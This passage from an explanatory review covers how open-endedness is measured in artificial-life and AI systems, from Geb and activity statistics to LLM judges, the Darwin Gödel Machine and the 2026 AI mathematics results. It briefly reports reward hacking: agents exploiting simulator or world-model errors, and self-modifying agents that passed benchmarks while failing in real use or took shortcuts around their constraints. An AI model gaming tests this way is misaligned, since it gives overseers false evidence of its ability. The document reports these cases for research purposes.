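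Writing environments as code removes the fixed list of obstacles, but the program still has to run in a simulator. If the simulator models only solid objects that push and block one another, no program written for it will let an agent discover chemistry. The agent's body and network also set a limit, as they do in POET, because an environment that the agent can't learn to handle is no use as a stepping stone.

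The language model adds another limit, because the agents only encounter the programs it proposes, and its proposals draw on patterns in human writing and code. If the model never changes and receives no information about the agents' progress, the earlier argument about fixed datasets applies to it, and an observer who had learned its patterns would eventually stop being surprised. The agents' successes and failures can supply new information. For example, a report that the agents can now climb stairs but not open doors could lead the model to write a program it would not otherwise have written. How much this helps depends on how much the agents' results reveal that the model couldn't have predicted.

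### Environments learned from recordings

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next from what has happened so far and what the agent does. An agent can practise inside these predictions without a hand-written simulator. Genie, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, generates interactive environments in this way.

Hughes and colleagues, most of whom also worked on Genie, proposed combining such models with a second learned model that judges whether the agent has succeeded. They expected this to provide a curriculum from a far larger and more realistic range of tasks than existing simulators offered, but they reported no experiment with the combination.

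A world model learns to generate environments from recordings. It can combine familiar things in new ways, but its predictions are likely to be least reliable when an agent does something that nobody recorded, as an inventive agent would. Agents are also good at finding mistakes in a simulator, as the box-riding seekers did in hide-and-seek. In a learned world, an agent could get its reward by exploiting a wrong prediction, and the skill would be worthless anywhere else. The model that judges success could make the same kind of mistake. Recordings of agents trying their new skills in the real world would correct some of these errors, but collecting them is slower and more expensive than practice inside the model.

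Hughes and colleagues also suggest using the Internet as a training environment. It is extremely varied and keeps growing while the agents learn. But for now, much of that growth comes from people, so an agent that only reads web pages is following an open-ended process that others sustain. The environment changes with the agents only if what they write, build or sell there creates new problems for later agents.

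## How can open-endedness be measured?

Enhanced POET's count of new obstacle courses was still rising when its runs ended, and nobody can tell from the runs alone when it would have stopped. Every attempt to measure open-endedness has this problem, because researchers have only finite records from which to judge a property defined for endless sequences.

A finite record of artifacts can neither confirm nor refute the novelty condition that Hughes and colleagues proposed, under which every later artifact must be followed by one that is harder to predict. If a record holds 1,000 artifacts and number 900 is the hardest to predict, a harder one might still arrive as number 1,001 or number 1,000,000, or it might never arrive. A finite record can refute learnability but never confirm it, because learnability fails if a longer history makes even one artifact harder to predict. If the artifacts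 are partly random, refuting learnability takes several runs, since the condition concerns an average and a single run might be unlucky.

Adding a time horizon τ to the definition solves only part of the problem, because it keeps t and T below τ but sets no limit on T′, the later and harder artifact that novelty requires. With a horizon of 1,000, a harder artifact at number 5,000 would still count. A long enough record can now confirm novelty, because there are finitely many cases to check, but no record can refute it. Keeping T′ below 1,000 too would make every system fail, since one of any finite set of artifacts must be the hardest. A test therefore needs a second limit, for example that each of the first 1,000 artifacts must be followed by a harder one among the first 2,000. A record of 2,000 artifacts can confirm or refute that claim, but it is much weaker than the claim that novelty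 never ends.

### Counting what survives

Bedau and Packard's activity statistics, the oldest family of measures, do not require an observer. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, start from the idea that a useful innovation tends to persist. The user chooses which components of a system to follow, such as genes, genotypes or families of species. Each component has a counter that rises by 1 for every time step in which it exists. When a component goes extinct, its counter no longer contributes to the total.

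Here is a count for four genotypes over four steps:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Genotype B | – | 1 | 2 | extinct |
| Genotype C | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| Genotype D | – | – | – | 1 |
| Diversity (genotypes alive) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Total activity | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Mean activity | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.33 |

Another statistic, new activity, includes only components that have just reached an age at which luck is unlikely to explain their survival. If that age is two steps, only genotype C qualifies at step 4, and new activity is its count of 2 divided by the diversity of 3, or 0.67.

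Bedau and colleagues sort systems into three classes. Systems in the first class show no adaptive activity. In the second, new adaptations keep appearing, but total activity stays bounded because old adaptations disappear as fast as new ones arrive. In the third, new activity stays above zero and total activity grows without limit. Total activity is diversity multiplied by mean activity, so it can grow because components become more numerous, last longer, or both.

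To measure how long components survive by luck, the researchers run a "shadow" of the system without selection, much like the control that Yaeger and colleagues used in Polyworld. Suppose 30 per cent of genotypes reach an age of two steps in the shadow and 25 per cent do in the real run, but 1 per cent reach five steps in the shadow and 10 per cent do in the real run. Survival is then a sign of usefulness at five steps but not at two.

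Bedau and colleagues applied the statistics to Echo, John Holland's simulated world of agents that fight, trade and mate, and to families of species in the fossil record. They found unbounded growth in the fossil record but not in Echo. Nobody can run a shadow of life on Earth, so they assumed that any family in the fossil record was well adapted, because a badly adapted one would probably have died out before leaving fossils.

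### Geb passes the test

Geb was the first artificial world to pass the test. Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents that Actively Process* describes it as a 20-by-20 grid with room for one agent in each square. An agent's genes direct the growth of a neural network, which makes the agent turn, move, fight or mate. There is no fitness function, so an agent's success depends entirely on what it and the others do. Channon tracked the genetic rules that agents used to grow their networks. In a typical run of six million time steps, with more than 580 million births, new activity stayed above zero and total activity kept growing. The number of different rules in use could not grow indefinitely in such a small world, so the growth in total activity came from rules that lasted longer and longer.

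Channon then looked for faults in the test. The shadow population starts identical to the real one but drifts away from it, and after millions of steps it no longer indicates what chance would do to the real population. The mean is also easy to inflate, because if diversity is bounded, a single gene that never disappears is enough to make it grow forever.

In Channon's revised test, the program resets the shadow to a copy of the real population every 1,000 steps. A rule gains a point if it survives to the next check only in the real population, and loses a point if it survives only in the shadow. Rules that survive in both gain nothing, because chance alone would have kept them. The median score must grow as well as the total, so a few ancient rules can't decide the result. Geb passed again, although 5 of the 20 runs failed. The population effectively died out in three of those runs, and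 the only remaining species stopped reproducing in the other two.

### What did passing prove?

Before Geb appeared, Maley had built toy worlds in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* to see how little it takes to pass the original test. In one of them, every square of a grid holds a host with a fixed pattern of 32 bits. Parasites with patterns closer to the host's displace those that match less well, and their offspring spread to neighbouring squares with occasional mutations. Diversity grew steadily as the parasites filled the grid, and new activity rose. Maley judged that this world had technically passed but that nobody would accept it as open-ended, because the programmer had set its niches and its products would never surprise anyone.

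Channon disputes that it passed at all, because the world had less new activity than its shadow and Maley had looked only at its early growth. Maley expected new activity to overtake the shadow's in a longer run, and considered early growth the right comparison because life on Earth has probably not filled its available space either. They disagree mainly about how far one may extrapolate from a finite record.

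There is better evidence that the revised test is hard to pass by accident. Channon's later paper, *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, cites Stout and Spector's attempts to fool the test. They used drifting populations and fitness functions that stayed fixed or changed at regular intervals, and none of their systems passed.

Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues argue in *The MODES Toolbox* that if selection keeps just over half of a population's components unchanged, the median age rises forever, even if the rest of the population only replaces one short-lived novelty with another. This objection affects Geb more directly. Geb passed because its rules grew older, not because it had more of them, so its result could partly reflect the preservation of old inventions.

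Watching Geb doesn't settle the question, because Channon could hardly interpret anything that evolved after the first few behaviours. The first dominant species turns in tight circles while fighting and mating. Then "rebels" evolve, which turn to face the circling agents and attack them. In further tests, the number of genes used by the most complex agent grew only with the logarithm of the limits on population and network size. Channon estimated that even a world with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents would reach only about 53 active genes per agent, whereas a mouse or a nematode worm has about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Geb is therefore good evidence that adaptations can keep accumulating in an artificial world, but not that the result resembles the history of life.

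### Four measures instead of one verdict

A pass-or-fail test is little help to a designer who wants to know whether the latest modification was an improvement. Dolson and colleagues therefore treat open-endedness as a matter of degree and measure four things:

- **Change:** does the information in the population's genomes keep changing?
- **Novelty:** do types appear that the population has never contained before?
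- **Complexity:** how much meaningful information does an individual's genome contain?
- **Ecology:** how diverse are the types that live side by side?

Dolson and colleagues argue that novelty requires change, and that complexity and diversity can't increase indefinitely without novelty. A population that alternates between types A and B keeps changing but produces no novelty. If it instead goes from A to B to C to D, it produces novelty, but neither complexity nor diversity grows if the types are equally simple and each replaces the last. A designer can check for change first, then novelty, then growth in complexity and diversity, to find where a system stalls.

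The toolbox replaces the shadow run, which is difficult to build for many systems, with a simpler filter that counts only lineages whose descendants survive for many generations. Channon objects that lineages can also survive by luck, which the shadow was meant to rule out. The filter makes the measures easier to use but leaves more doubt about whether selection caused the result. This doubt matters most for complexity, which can rise by drift alone.

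Dolson and colleagues tested the measures on Avida and on a standard mathematical model of evolution, and the results agreed with what was already known about both. They also considered how to apply the measures to a laboratory experiment in which 12 populations of *E. coli* had evolved for more than 60,000 generations, although complexity is harder to measure in living cells than in software. Each population descends from a single ancestor, so any ecological variety must have evolved during the experiment. In one population, bacteria came to specialize in different resources, and some fed on what others produced.

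Before the toolbox was complete, Soros used an early version of the four measures in Chromaria, the world of coloured creatures. She grouped the creatures into species by their colour patterns and measured complexity by the number of elements in their neural networks. These choices make sense for Chromaria, but another world would need different ones. A score based on network size is hard to compare with one based on genes.

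Once criteria for open-endedness are published, someone can also design a system just to satisfy them. A simple count of new types would rise forever in Hintze's deliberately simple model, but Packard and colleagues say its entities are not new in geometry, dynamics or function. Hintze concluded that researchers need sharper definitions of complexity, both for the entities and for their interactions.

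### Can a fixed measure ever be enough?

Some researchers doubt that sharper definitions would solve the problem. Kenneth Stanley and Lisa Soros argued in 2016 that subjective judgement is unavoidable, because whether something new is interesting depends on the observer. Counting genes or species can't identify which of them deserve attention, so somebody has to look at what the system makes.

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham raised a different problem in 2023. A measure has to specify what to measure, but an open-ended system produces kinds of things that nobody specified. If a biologist had started counting types of cell two billion years ago, the count would have gone up as usual when animals appeared, without any sign that cells had begun to form bodies. A fixed measure will miss new kinds of things like these, so the measure has to keep changing.

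Hughes and colleagues reply that fixing the observer makes the claim testable. They also suggest that reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions all approached Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. This is a reason to hope for agreement, but it provides no way to check for it, because no computer can carry out the method exactly.

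The reply still relies on judgement, but makes it explicit. Somebody has to choose the observer and the loss function, and Stanley and Soros could say that this choice decides what counts as interesting. The reply works better against Stepney and Hickinbotham, because an observer who predicts raw data doesn't need a list of kinds. The first bodies will show up as unexpected clusters of cells if the record contains every cell's position, but not if it contains only a tally of cell types. A prediction test can therefore detect kinds of novelty that nobody foresaw, if they leave a trace in the data.

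Packard and colleagues describe a study of patents by Bedau and colleagues that works in a similar way. A learning algorithm follows the stream of new patents, and a new cluster of inventions counts as interesting once the algorithm can detect it as statistically significant. The researchers don't have to name the clusters beforehand, but they did choose to apply the algorithm to patents.

### Filling in a table of losses

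The formal definition suggests a direct test with a learning program as the observer:

1. Record the artifacts in order.
2. Train the program on the first t artifacts, then stop its training.
3. Measure its loss on each later artifact and enter the results as one row of a table.
4. Repeat with larger values of t.
5. Check whether losses reach new highs along the rows and fall down the columns.

Here is what the table might look like, with invented losses averaged over blocks of ten artifacts:

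| Trained on | Artifacts 11–20 | Artifacts 21–30 | Artifacts 31–40 | Artifacts 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| First 20 | – | 3.9 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| First 30 | – | – | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| First 40 | – | – | – | 4.4 |

In the first row, the loss dips from 5.1 to 4.8 before reaching 6.3, which novelty allows. The table ends with artifacts 41 to 50, so we can't tell whether something harder comes after them. In the last column, the loss rises from 5.6 to 5.7 when the program trains on 30 artifacts instead of 20. That breaks the strict learnability condition, but the rise could be due to chance. Training several copies of the program from different random starting points would show how much the loss usually varies by chance. The weaker version of learnability, which tolerates occasional rises, is a more realistic standard.

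Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. The first is to shuffle the artifacts, which makes every later artifact equally hard to predict on average, so the rows should become flat. If they still rise, something is wrong with the procedure. The second is to compare the system's table with one from a shadow run. Genetic drift accumulates much like a random walk, so it could produce the expected pattern in both rows and columns without any adaptation. If the two tables look the same, the test has probably detected drift.

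The program may also cause a failure. A small network that forgets its early training will make a learnable system look unlearnable, as the observer who remembered only two blocks did. Testing programs of several sizes would show whether the failure disappears with more capacity. Hughes and colleagues did not fill in such a table for AlphaGo, AdA or POET, so they judged these systems by argument instead of measured predictions.

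### Language models as judges

People can't read thousands of artifacts from every run, so researchers have begun to use foundation models as observers. ASAL, which Akarsh Kumar and colleagues presented in 2024, searches for interesting artificial worlds using pictures of them. A model trained on images and text converts each picture into a list of numbers. To look for open-endedness, ASAL measures novelty as the distance between each picture and the most similar earlier one from the same world, and favours worlds where even the closest match is not very close. Because the model never learns from these pictures, the score doesn't measure learnability.

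*TerraLingua* uses a language model as an "AI Anthropologist" to study a small society of other language models. Twenty agents start on a grid, where they search for food, reproduce, die and leave written notes, called artifacts, that others can read and edit. The AI Anthropologist compares each new artifact with all earlier ones from the same run and gives it a novelty score from 0 to 5, averaged over five attempts. A separate formula measures complexity by combining the sophistication of the vocabulary, the depth of the grammar, how poorly the text compresses and how hard it is for a language model to predict.

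The team ran each version of the world five times. In the basic version, food was scarce and notes cost nothing to write.

| Version | Notes scored above 4.2 for novelty | Average complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Agents told to be creative | 0.19% | 0.73 |
| Basic version | 0.21% | 0.68 |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 1.06% | 0.63 |
| Writing a note costs energy | 0.98% | 0.60 |
| Agents can't read existing notes | 0.12% | 0.60 |

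The two versions with the largest shares of highly novel notes produced less complex notes than the basic and creative versions. A version without personality traits matched the basic version's complexity of 0.68. But novelty and complexity don't generally trade off, because the agents that couldn't read notes scored lowest on novelty and tied for lowest on complexity.

The team also traced which notes had built on earlier ones. The longest chains averaged 175 notes in the basic version and 102 with plentiful food. The team concludes that the extra novelty in the well-fed societies was mostly noise, and that a judge of open-endedness should look for lasting lines of development and growing complexity as well as novelty. The comparison of chains is not clear-cut, because the well-fed societies lasted only 419 time steps on average, compared with about 1,671 for the basic ones, and so had less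 time to build long chains.

The complexity scores are also doubtful evidence of a growing culture. The agents told to be creative had the highest average score, but they neglected to find food and their societies died out after about 108 steps. Their notes may have been elaborate because the instructions encouraged it. A string of random letters would also score high on two parts of the formula, poor compression and surprise.

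### How far can such judges be trusted?

In *TerraLingua*, the note "Hello, I'm alive!" received the maximum novelty score of 5 because it was among the first in its run. A greeting one step later, which offered to trade or cooperate, received 1. These scores are reasonable as measures of what is new in this small world, but would be absurd as measures of what is new to a person, or to a model that has read millions of greetings. Researchers who use a model as a judge have to state which kind of novelty they mean, since the same model could judge either kind and give opposite results.

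Averaging five scores removes some of the randomness in a judge's answers, but not a consistent bias. If a model always scores grand language as if it were a new idea, all five scores will be too high. The problem could be worse when the judge and the agents are language models trained on much the same text, because they may have learned the same standard for what counts as creative. Comparing the scores with those of human readers can reveal such a bias, but only for artifacts that people can still understand.

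A judge is easier to trust if it has no influence on what it judges. The *TerraLingua* judge reads the records afterwards, so the agents cannot tailor their writing to it. In OMNI, by contrast, a model's judgement of what is interesting helps determine what the agents practise next. A search that selects for high scores will also find outputs that the judge wrongly scores highly. A high score from the judge that guided the search is therefore weak evidence, and a separate judge should make the final assessment.

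*TerraLingua* predicts that such judges will have to become more powerful as the agents do. This conflicts with Hughes and colleagues' requirement of a fixed observer. If a better model replaces the judge halfway through a long study, a jump in measured novelty could come from the system or from the new judge. If researchers have kept the entire record, they can avoid this confusion by having the new model rescore it.

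A language model could also fill in the table of losses, which would test learnability as well as novelty. It assigns a probability to any piece of text, so its loss on a later note can be calculated in bits. The experimenter would give the model the first 100 notes from a run and measure its loss on note 1,000, then do the same with the first 500. The model needs no retraining because it picks up patterns from the text it is given. Part of any drop in loss would come merely from seeing more of the agents' names and writing style. To separate this from learning about the society's ideas, the experimenter could shuffle the earlier notes, or replace some of them with notes from another run in the same style, and see how much of the improvement remains.

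## Are systems built on language models open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues concluded that a language model trained once on a fixed dataset is not open-ended, but did not settle whether a larger system containing one could be. Researchers have since built many such systems. In most of them, a language model proposes a change, usually to a computer program, and a test scores the result. An archive stores varied results, including mediocre ones, so that later changes can start from any of them. This is an evolutionary algorithm with a language model in place of random mutation. Random changes usually break a program, whereas a model trained on a lot of code tends to propose changes that run.

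Nobody can watch a system forever to see whether it keeps producing novelty, so it's more practical to ask who supplies its problems, who supplies the test of success, and whether its output has levelled off. If people keep supplying the problems, part of the novelty comes from them. If the test never changes, the system may discard valuable results that the test doesn't reward.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

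Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible to find, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with experiments. The system evolves coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read files, edit them and run commands. An agent is itself software, so it can edit its own code. The language model never changes, so only the tools, instructions and procedures around it can improve.

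A run starts with one simple agent and repeats five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, such as a better editing tool.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and larger sets if it does well enough.
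5. The agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however low its score.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. Suppose the archive holds one agent that solves half the tasks and has four offspring, one that solves 40 per cent and has none, and one that solves 20 per cent and has none. Their weights are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05, so the system picks them 24, 65 and 11 per cent of the time. The best agent is not the favourite, because the system has already tried several changes to it, and even the worst one gets an occasional turn.

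### What the archive and the self-modification added

Each run produced 80 new agents. On SWE-bench, where agents fix faults in existing software, the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, where they write programs in several languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent on a sample of 50 tasks, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The improvements were practical. For example, later agents could view and replace a few lines instead of a whole file, or make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

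Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts removed. The Polyglot scores here are for the 50-task sample.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| The starting agent writes every modification | 39% | 28% |
| No archive: always modifies the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

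Without the archive, the agents hardly improved. But that version had to build on its latest agent even after a bad change, so it lost both the variety of agents and the ability to go back. The version that always modified the best agent is a better test of stepping stones. It could ignore a bad change but never built on a mediocre agent, and it finished about 10 points behind the full system on SWE-bench. In the full system's SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their own parents.

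Self-modification contributed less than one might expect from the system's name. When the unimproved starting agent wrote every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, nearly two-thirds of the full gain, although progress soon tapered off. The gains carried over unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5 per cent of that benchmark's tasks, against 19 per cent for the starting agent. On Polyglot, using the agent evolved there instead of the starting agent improved the same model's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent.

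Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmarks, the language model and the rules of the archive for this loop, and the agents could not change any of them. It is unknown whether the agents would keep improving in a longer run, partly because a single run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks. As a next step, Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, as the obstacle courses do in POET.

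### AlphaEvolve and later systems

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses a similar design to improve algorithms. The user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. Gemini models then propose changes, and an archive partly inspired by MAP-Elites keeps a variety of candidates. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs. People, not AlphaEvolve, chose the goal of using fewer multiplications.

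The same is true of two 2025 systems from Sakana AI. ShinkaEvolve is designed to find good programs in few attempts. It solved hard optimization problems after testing only 150 candidates, and it devised a new rule for spreading work evenly across the parts of a large language model. ALE-Agent came first in a programming contest with 804 human participants, using an algorithm it devised itself. A numerical objective guided ShinkaEvolve, and the contest's scoring rules guided ALE-Agent.

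Other researchers changed how the Darwin Gödel Machine searches. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how well its descendants do. This gives direct credit to agents that lead to better ones, even though their own scores may not reflect that value. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a software problem, so it doesn't need a separate period of evolution. Both systems still rely on software tasks with a known standard of success.

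Hyperagents go further by letting the agent edit the procedure that produces its modifications. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls such systems "fully open-ended" and reports gains in more than one field. The term is generous, because editing that procedure removes only one fixed part of the design. If a benchmark still decides which changes are kept, the agent remains tied to what the benchmark measures.

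A fixed test can also mislead. Sakana AI says that its systems have produced self-modifications that passed benchmarks but failed in real use, and agents that found shortcuts around their constraints. Steadily rising scores on a benchmark may therefore reflect a growing skill at passing that benchmark.

### A paper that passed peer review

The AI Scientist, which its developers described in *Nature* in March 2026, has a less well-defined task. It generates research ideas, runs the experiments, writes the papers and reviews them. To see how human reviewers would rate its work, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organizers' consent. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

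The workshop accepted about 70 per cent of submissions, while the main conference accepted about a third. The result shows that an automated system can produce a paper that experts consider good enough for a workshop, but it doesn't show that the system can keep doing research that matters. One accepted paper is also weak evidence of open-endedness, which is a property of a sequence of outputs. A better test would be whether the system's hundredth paper builds on its earlier ones and still surprises its readers.

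### Research loops inside AI companies

The largest loops of this kind run inside the companies that make the models, where AI agents help to build their own successors. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that when staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 per cent of them in October, compared with 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

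Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to help from AI.

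These loops show no sign of levelling off, and unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine they also change the underlying model. But the figures are for people and AI working together. Staff hand over many of the tasks, supervise the work and decide what the next model should be good at. We can't tell from a 26 per cent share of the work how many of the goals came from Claude.

### Inventing concepts and recognizing their value

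Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that systems like these search within a space that people have defined. They argue that open-ended innovation also requires changing the space, and that two gaps prevent current AI from doing so.

The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing a concept instead of recombining old ones. "Entropy", for example, let physicists describe regularities that they couldn't easily express before. Cao and Yang say that a new concept π must meet two conditions. It has to shorten solutions across a whole family of tasks by more than it costs to define:

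L(π) + (total length of the solutions with π) < (total length of the solutions without π)

It also has to make at least one kind of task solvable that was previously out of reach within a given search budget.

Suppose ten programs of 50 lines each contain similar steps. A new function takes 30 lines to define and cuts each program to 20 lines. The total falls from 500 lines to 230, so the function meets the first condition. It meets the second if it also makes an eleventh task solvable. However, Cao and Yang give an unsolvable task an infinite length. Once the eleventh task is in the family, the total without the function is therefore infinite, and any function that makes all the tasks solvable meets the first condition, however wasteful it is. The first condition works as intended only if it counts just the tasks that were solvable without the function.

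Machines can already invent useful functions in narrow settings. DreamCoder, a program that learns to write programs, finds fragments that recur in its solutions, saves them as new functions and uses them on later tasks. People still supply its tasks and its test. Cao and Yang want a system that could do this in general. They imagine a model that has never been exposed to mathematics, sees five apples and seven chairs, and forms the concept of number. They assert that no current system could do this, but they base the claim on a thought experiment, not an experimental result.

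The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging a new idea before anyone knows what it is for. Sometimes the standard is clear but the answer takes years, as in a drug trial. It is harder to judge a concept whose value lies in questions nobody can yet ask. No benchmark at the time could have rewarded the inventor of "information" or "gene" for the science those concepts later made possible. Even a reward for compression progress, Schmidhuber's measure of interest, depends only on how much better the agent becomes at compressing its own stream of experience.

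Human researchers have the same difficulty. As Cao and Yang acknowledge, science copes with it partly by letting many people follow their curiosity, so that some apparently useless ideas survive until somebody needs them. An archive can also preserve such ideas, to a small extent. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps agents with low scores but rarely chooses them as parents, so an idea that needs 200 more steps to become useful would have little chance in a run of 80.

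Cao and Yang rank systems from level 0 to level 3. They put AlphaEvolve on level 1, because its language, goal and test are fixed, and The AI Scientist on level 2, because it also searches among research ideas and experimental designs. They reserve level 3 for systems that invent lasting concepts and revise their own standards, and have put no system there.

### Do language models keep giving the same answers?

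Varied proposals matter as much as a good test. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that language models repeat themselves and one another when a question has many good answers. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers were built around either a river or a weaver. Cao and Yang cite studies that found something similar in models' research ideas, which tend to combine existing ideas in a narrow range of ways.

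This is a problem for the common design. If every model suggests a river, adding models from other companies won't bring in many new stepping stones. But these studies measure answers to questions asked on their own. In an evolutionary loop, the model also sees earlier attempts and their scores, and ShinkaEvolve filters out proposals that are too similar to existing ones. Sameness in single answers makes a loop more likely to stall, but we can't use it to predict when that will happen.

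### The mathematical results of 2026

The strongest evidence against a low limit on what language models can discover appeared in the months after Cao and Yang published their paper in July 2026.

In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem from Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. Discussing these solutions in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), Fields medallist Timothy Gowers stressed that the models could prove difficult statements as well as find counterexamples. But he doubted that they were better than people at every aspect of mathematics, because at their speed they would then have produced a flood of results.

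Two months later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model completely solved 63 per cent of these problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made substantial progress on roughly one in eleven.

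One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and the Riemann hypothesis puts all the important ones at a real part of exactly 1/2. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which he found by working with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and several independent checking programs accepted it (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

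Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a single agent produced almost all of the 372 results from a single prompt. Most of them therefore did not come from the design described at the start of this section, so a major discovery does not require an evolving archive. An archive could still matter for a long series of discoveries, where each one has to start from the last.

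### New concepts or new combinations?

Several mathematicians have found familiar ideas in the proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognized one of his own methods, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model had used it to solve two problems that he said "could not be farther apart". The paper on the zeros of the zeta function introduces a new sieve, a tool for isolating particular numbers, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

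The Riemann proof also draws on established mathematics. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) traces the proof's hardest step to theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another, and to known techniques from number theory. The proof uses them in an unusual way, chaining together about √x theta lifts to study prime numbers up to x. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that length.

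By Cao and Yang's standard, this looks more like an extraordinary search through existing concepts than the invention of a new one. That standard may be too strict, though. Sauer called the two solutions that used his method "deeply creative", and remarked that mathematicians also have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects people who understood the "clever new ideas" in the October papers to do all sorts of new things with them (Aaronson, 2026). If he is right, some of those ideas may turn out to be the reusable concepts that Cao and Yang have in mind, but nobody can tell yet, which is another example of the verifier gap.

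Solving a famous problem may also be a poor way to look for new concepts. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes one of his best theorems as shockingly easy to prove once the preliminaries are right. In such a case the achievement is finding the right definitions, which a list of solved problems doesn't record.

Some of the results were stepping stones to others. The model's solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other results from the same release. Four more papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function. Alpöge recognized a limited version of the method he and Claude later extended in one of OpenAI's arguments. In that case, a person made the connection between one company's AI and another's. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says the Riemann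 proof, unlike other recent results, seems to have needed its human guide.

### Can people learn from the proofs?

The formal definition of open-endedness requires novelty and learnability, but not new concepts. The Riemann proof certainly surprised human mathematicians, and Yates compares it to move 37, AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol. It is less clear whether mathematicians can learn from the proof.

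Experts told Quanta Magazine that they could make no sense of Alpöge's outline. A version in ordinary mathematical language reportedly runs to about 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) argues that something that gives people no understanding isn't a proof.

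That objection is about the purpose of a proof, since the theorem is true whether or not anyone can follow the argument. The difficulty this poses for open-endedness may be temporary. Go players also took time to absorb AlphaGo's style, and Alpöge expects much shorter arguments to appear. McBurnett also cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants his field to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for finding its "right proof". If the search for right proofs falls far behind the supply of new ones, mathematics could stop being open-ended for people while remaining so for AI systems that can use one another's results.

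### Who chooses the problems?

The systems differ much more in what they have achieved than in where their goals come from.

| | Who chooses the problems | What decides success | Has output levelled off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its developers | Two coding benchmarks | Unknown beyond 80 new agents |
| AlphaEvolve | The user | The user's scoring program | Each problem has a best possible score |
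| The AI Scientist | People set the field, and the system picks the ideas | Automated and human reviewers | Unknown |
| Research agents in AI companies | Mostly staff | Tests and staff judgement | No, progress sped up in 2026 |
| OpenAI's October mathematics | Mathematicians, over many decades | Whether the proof is correct | No sign of it by December 2026 |
| The Riemann proof | Mathematicians, since the 19th century | The Lean checker | A single result |

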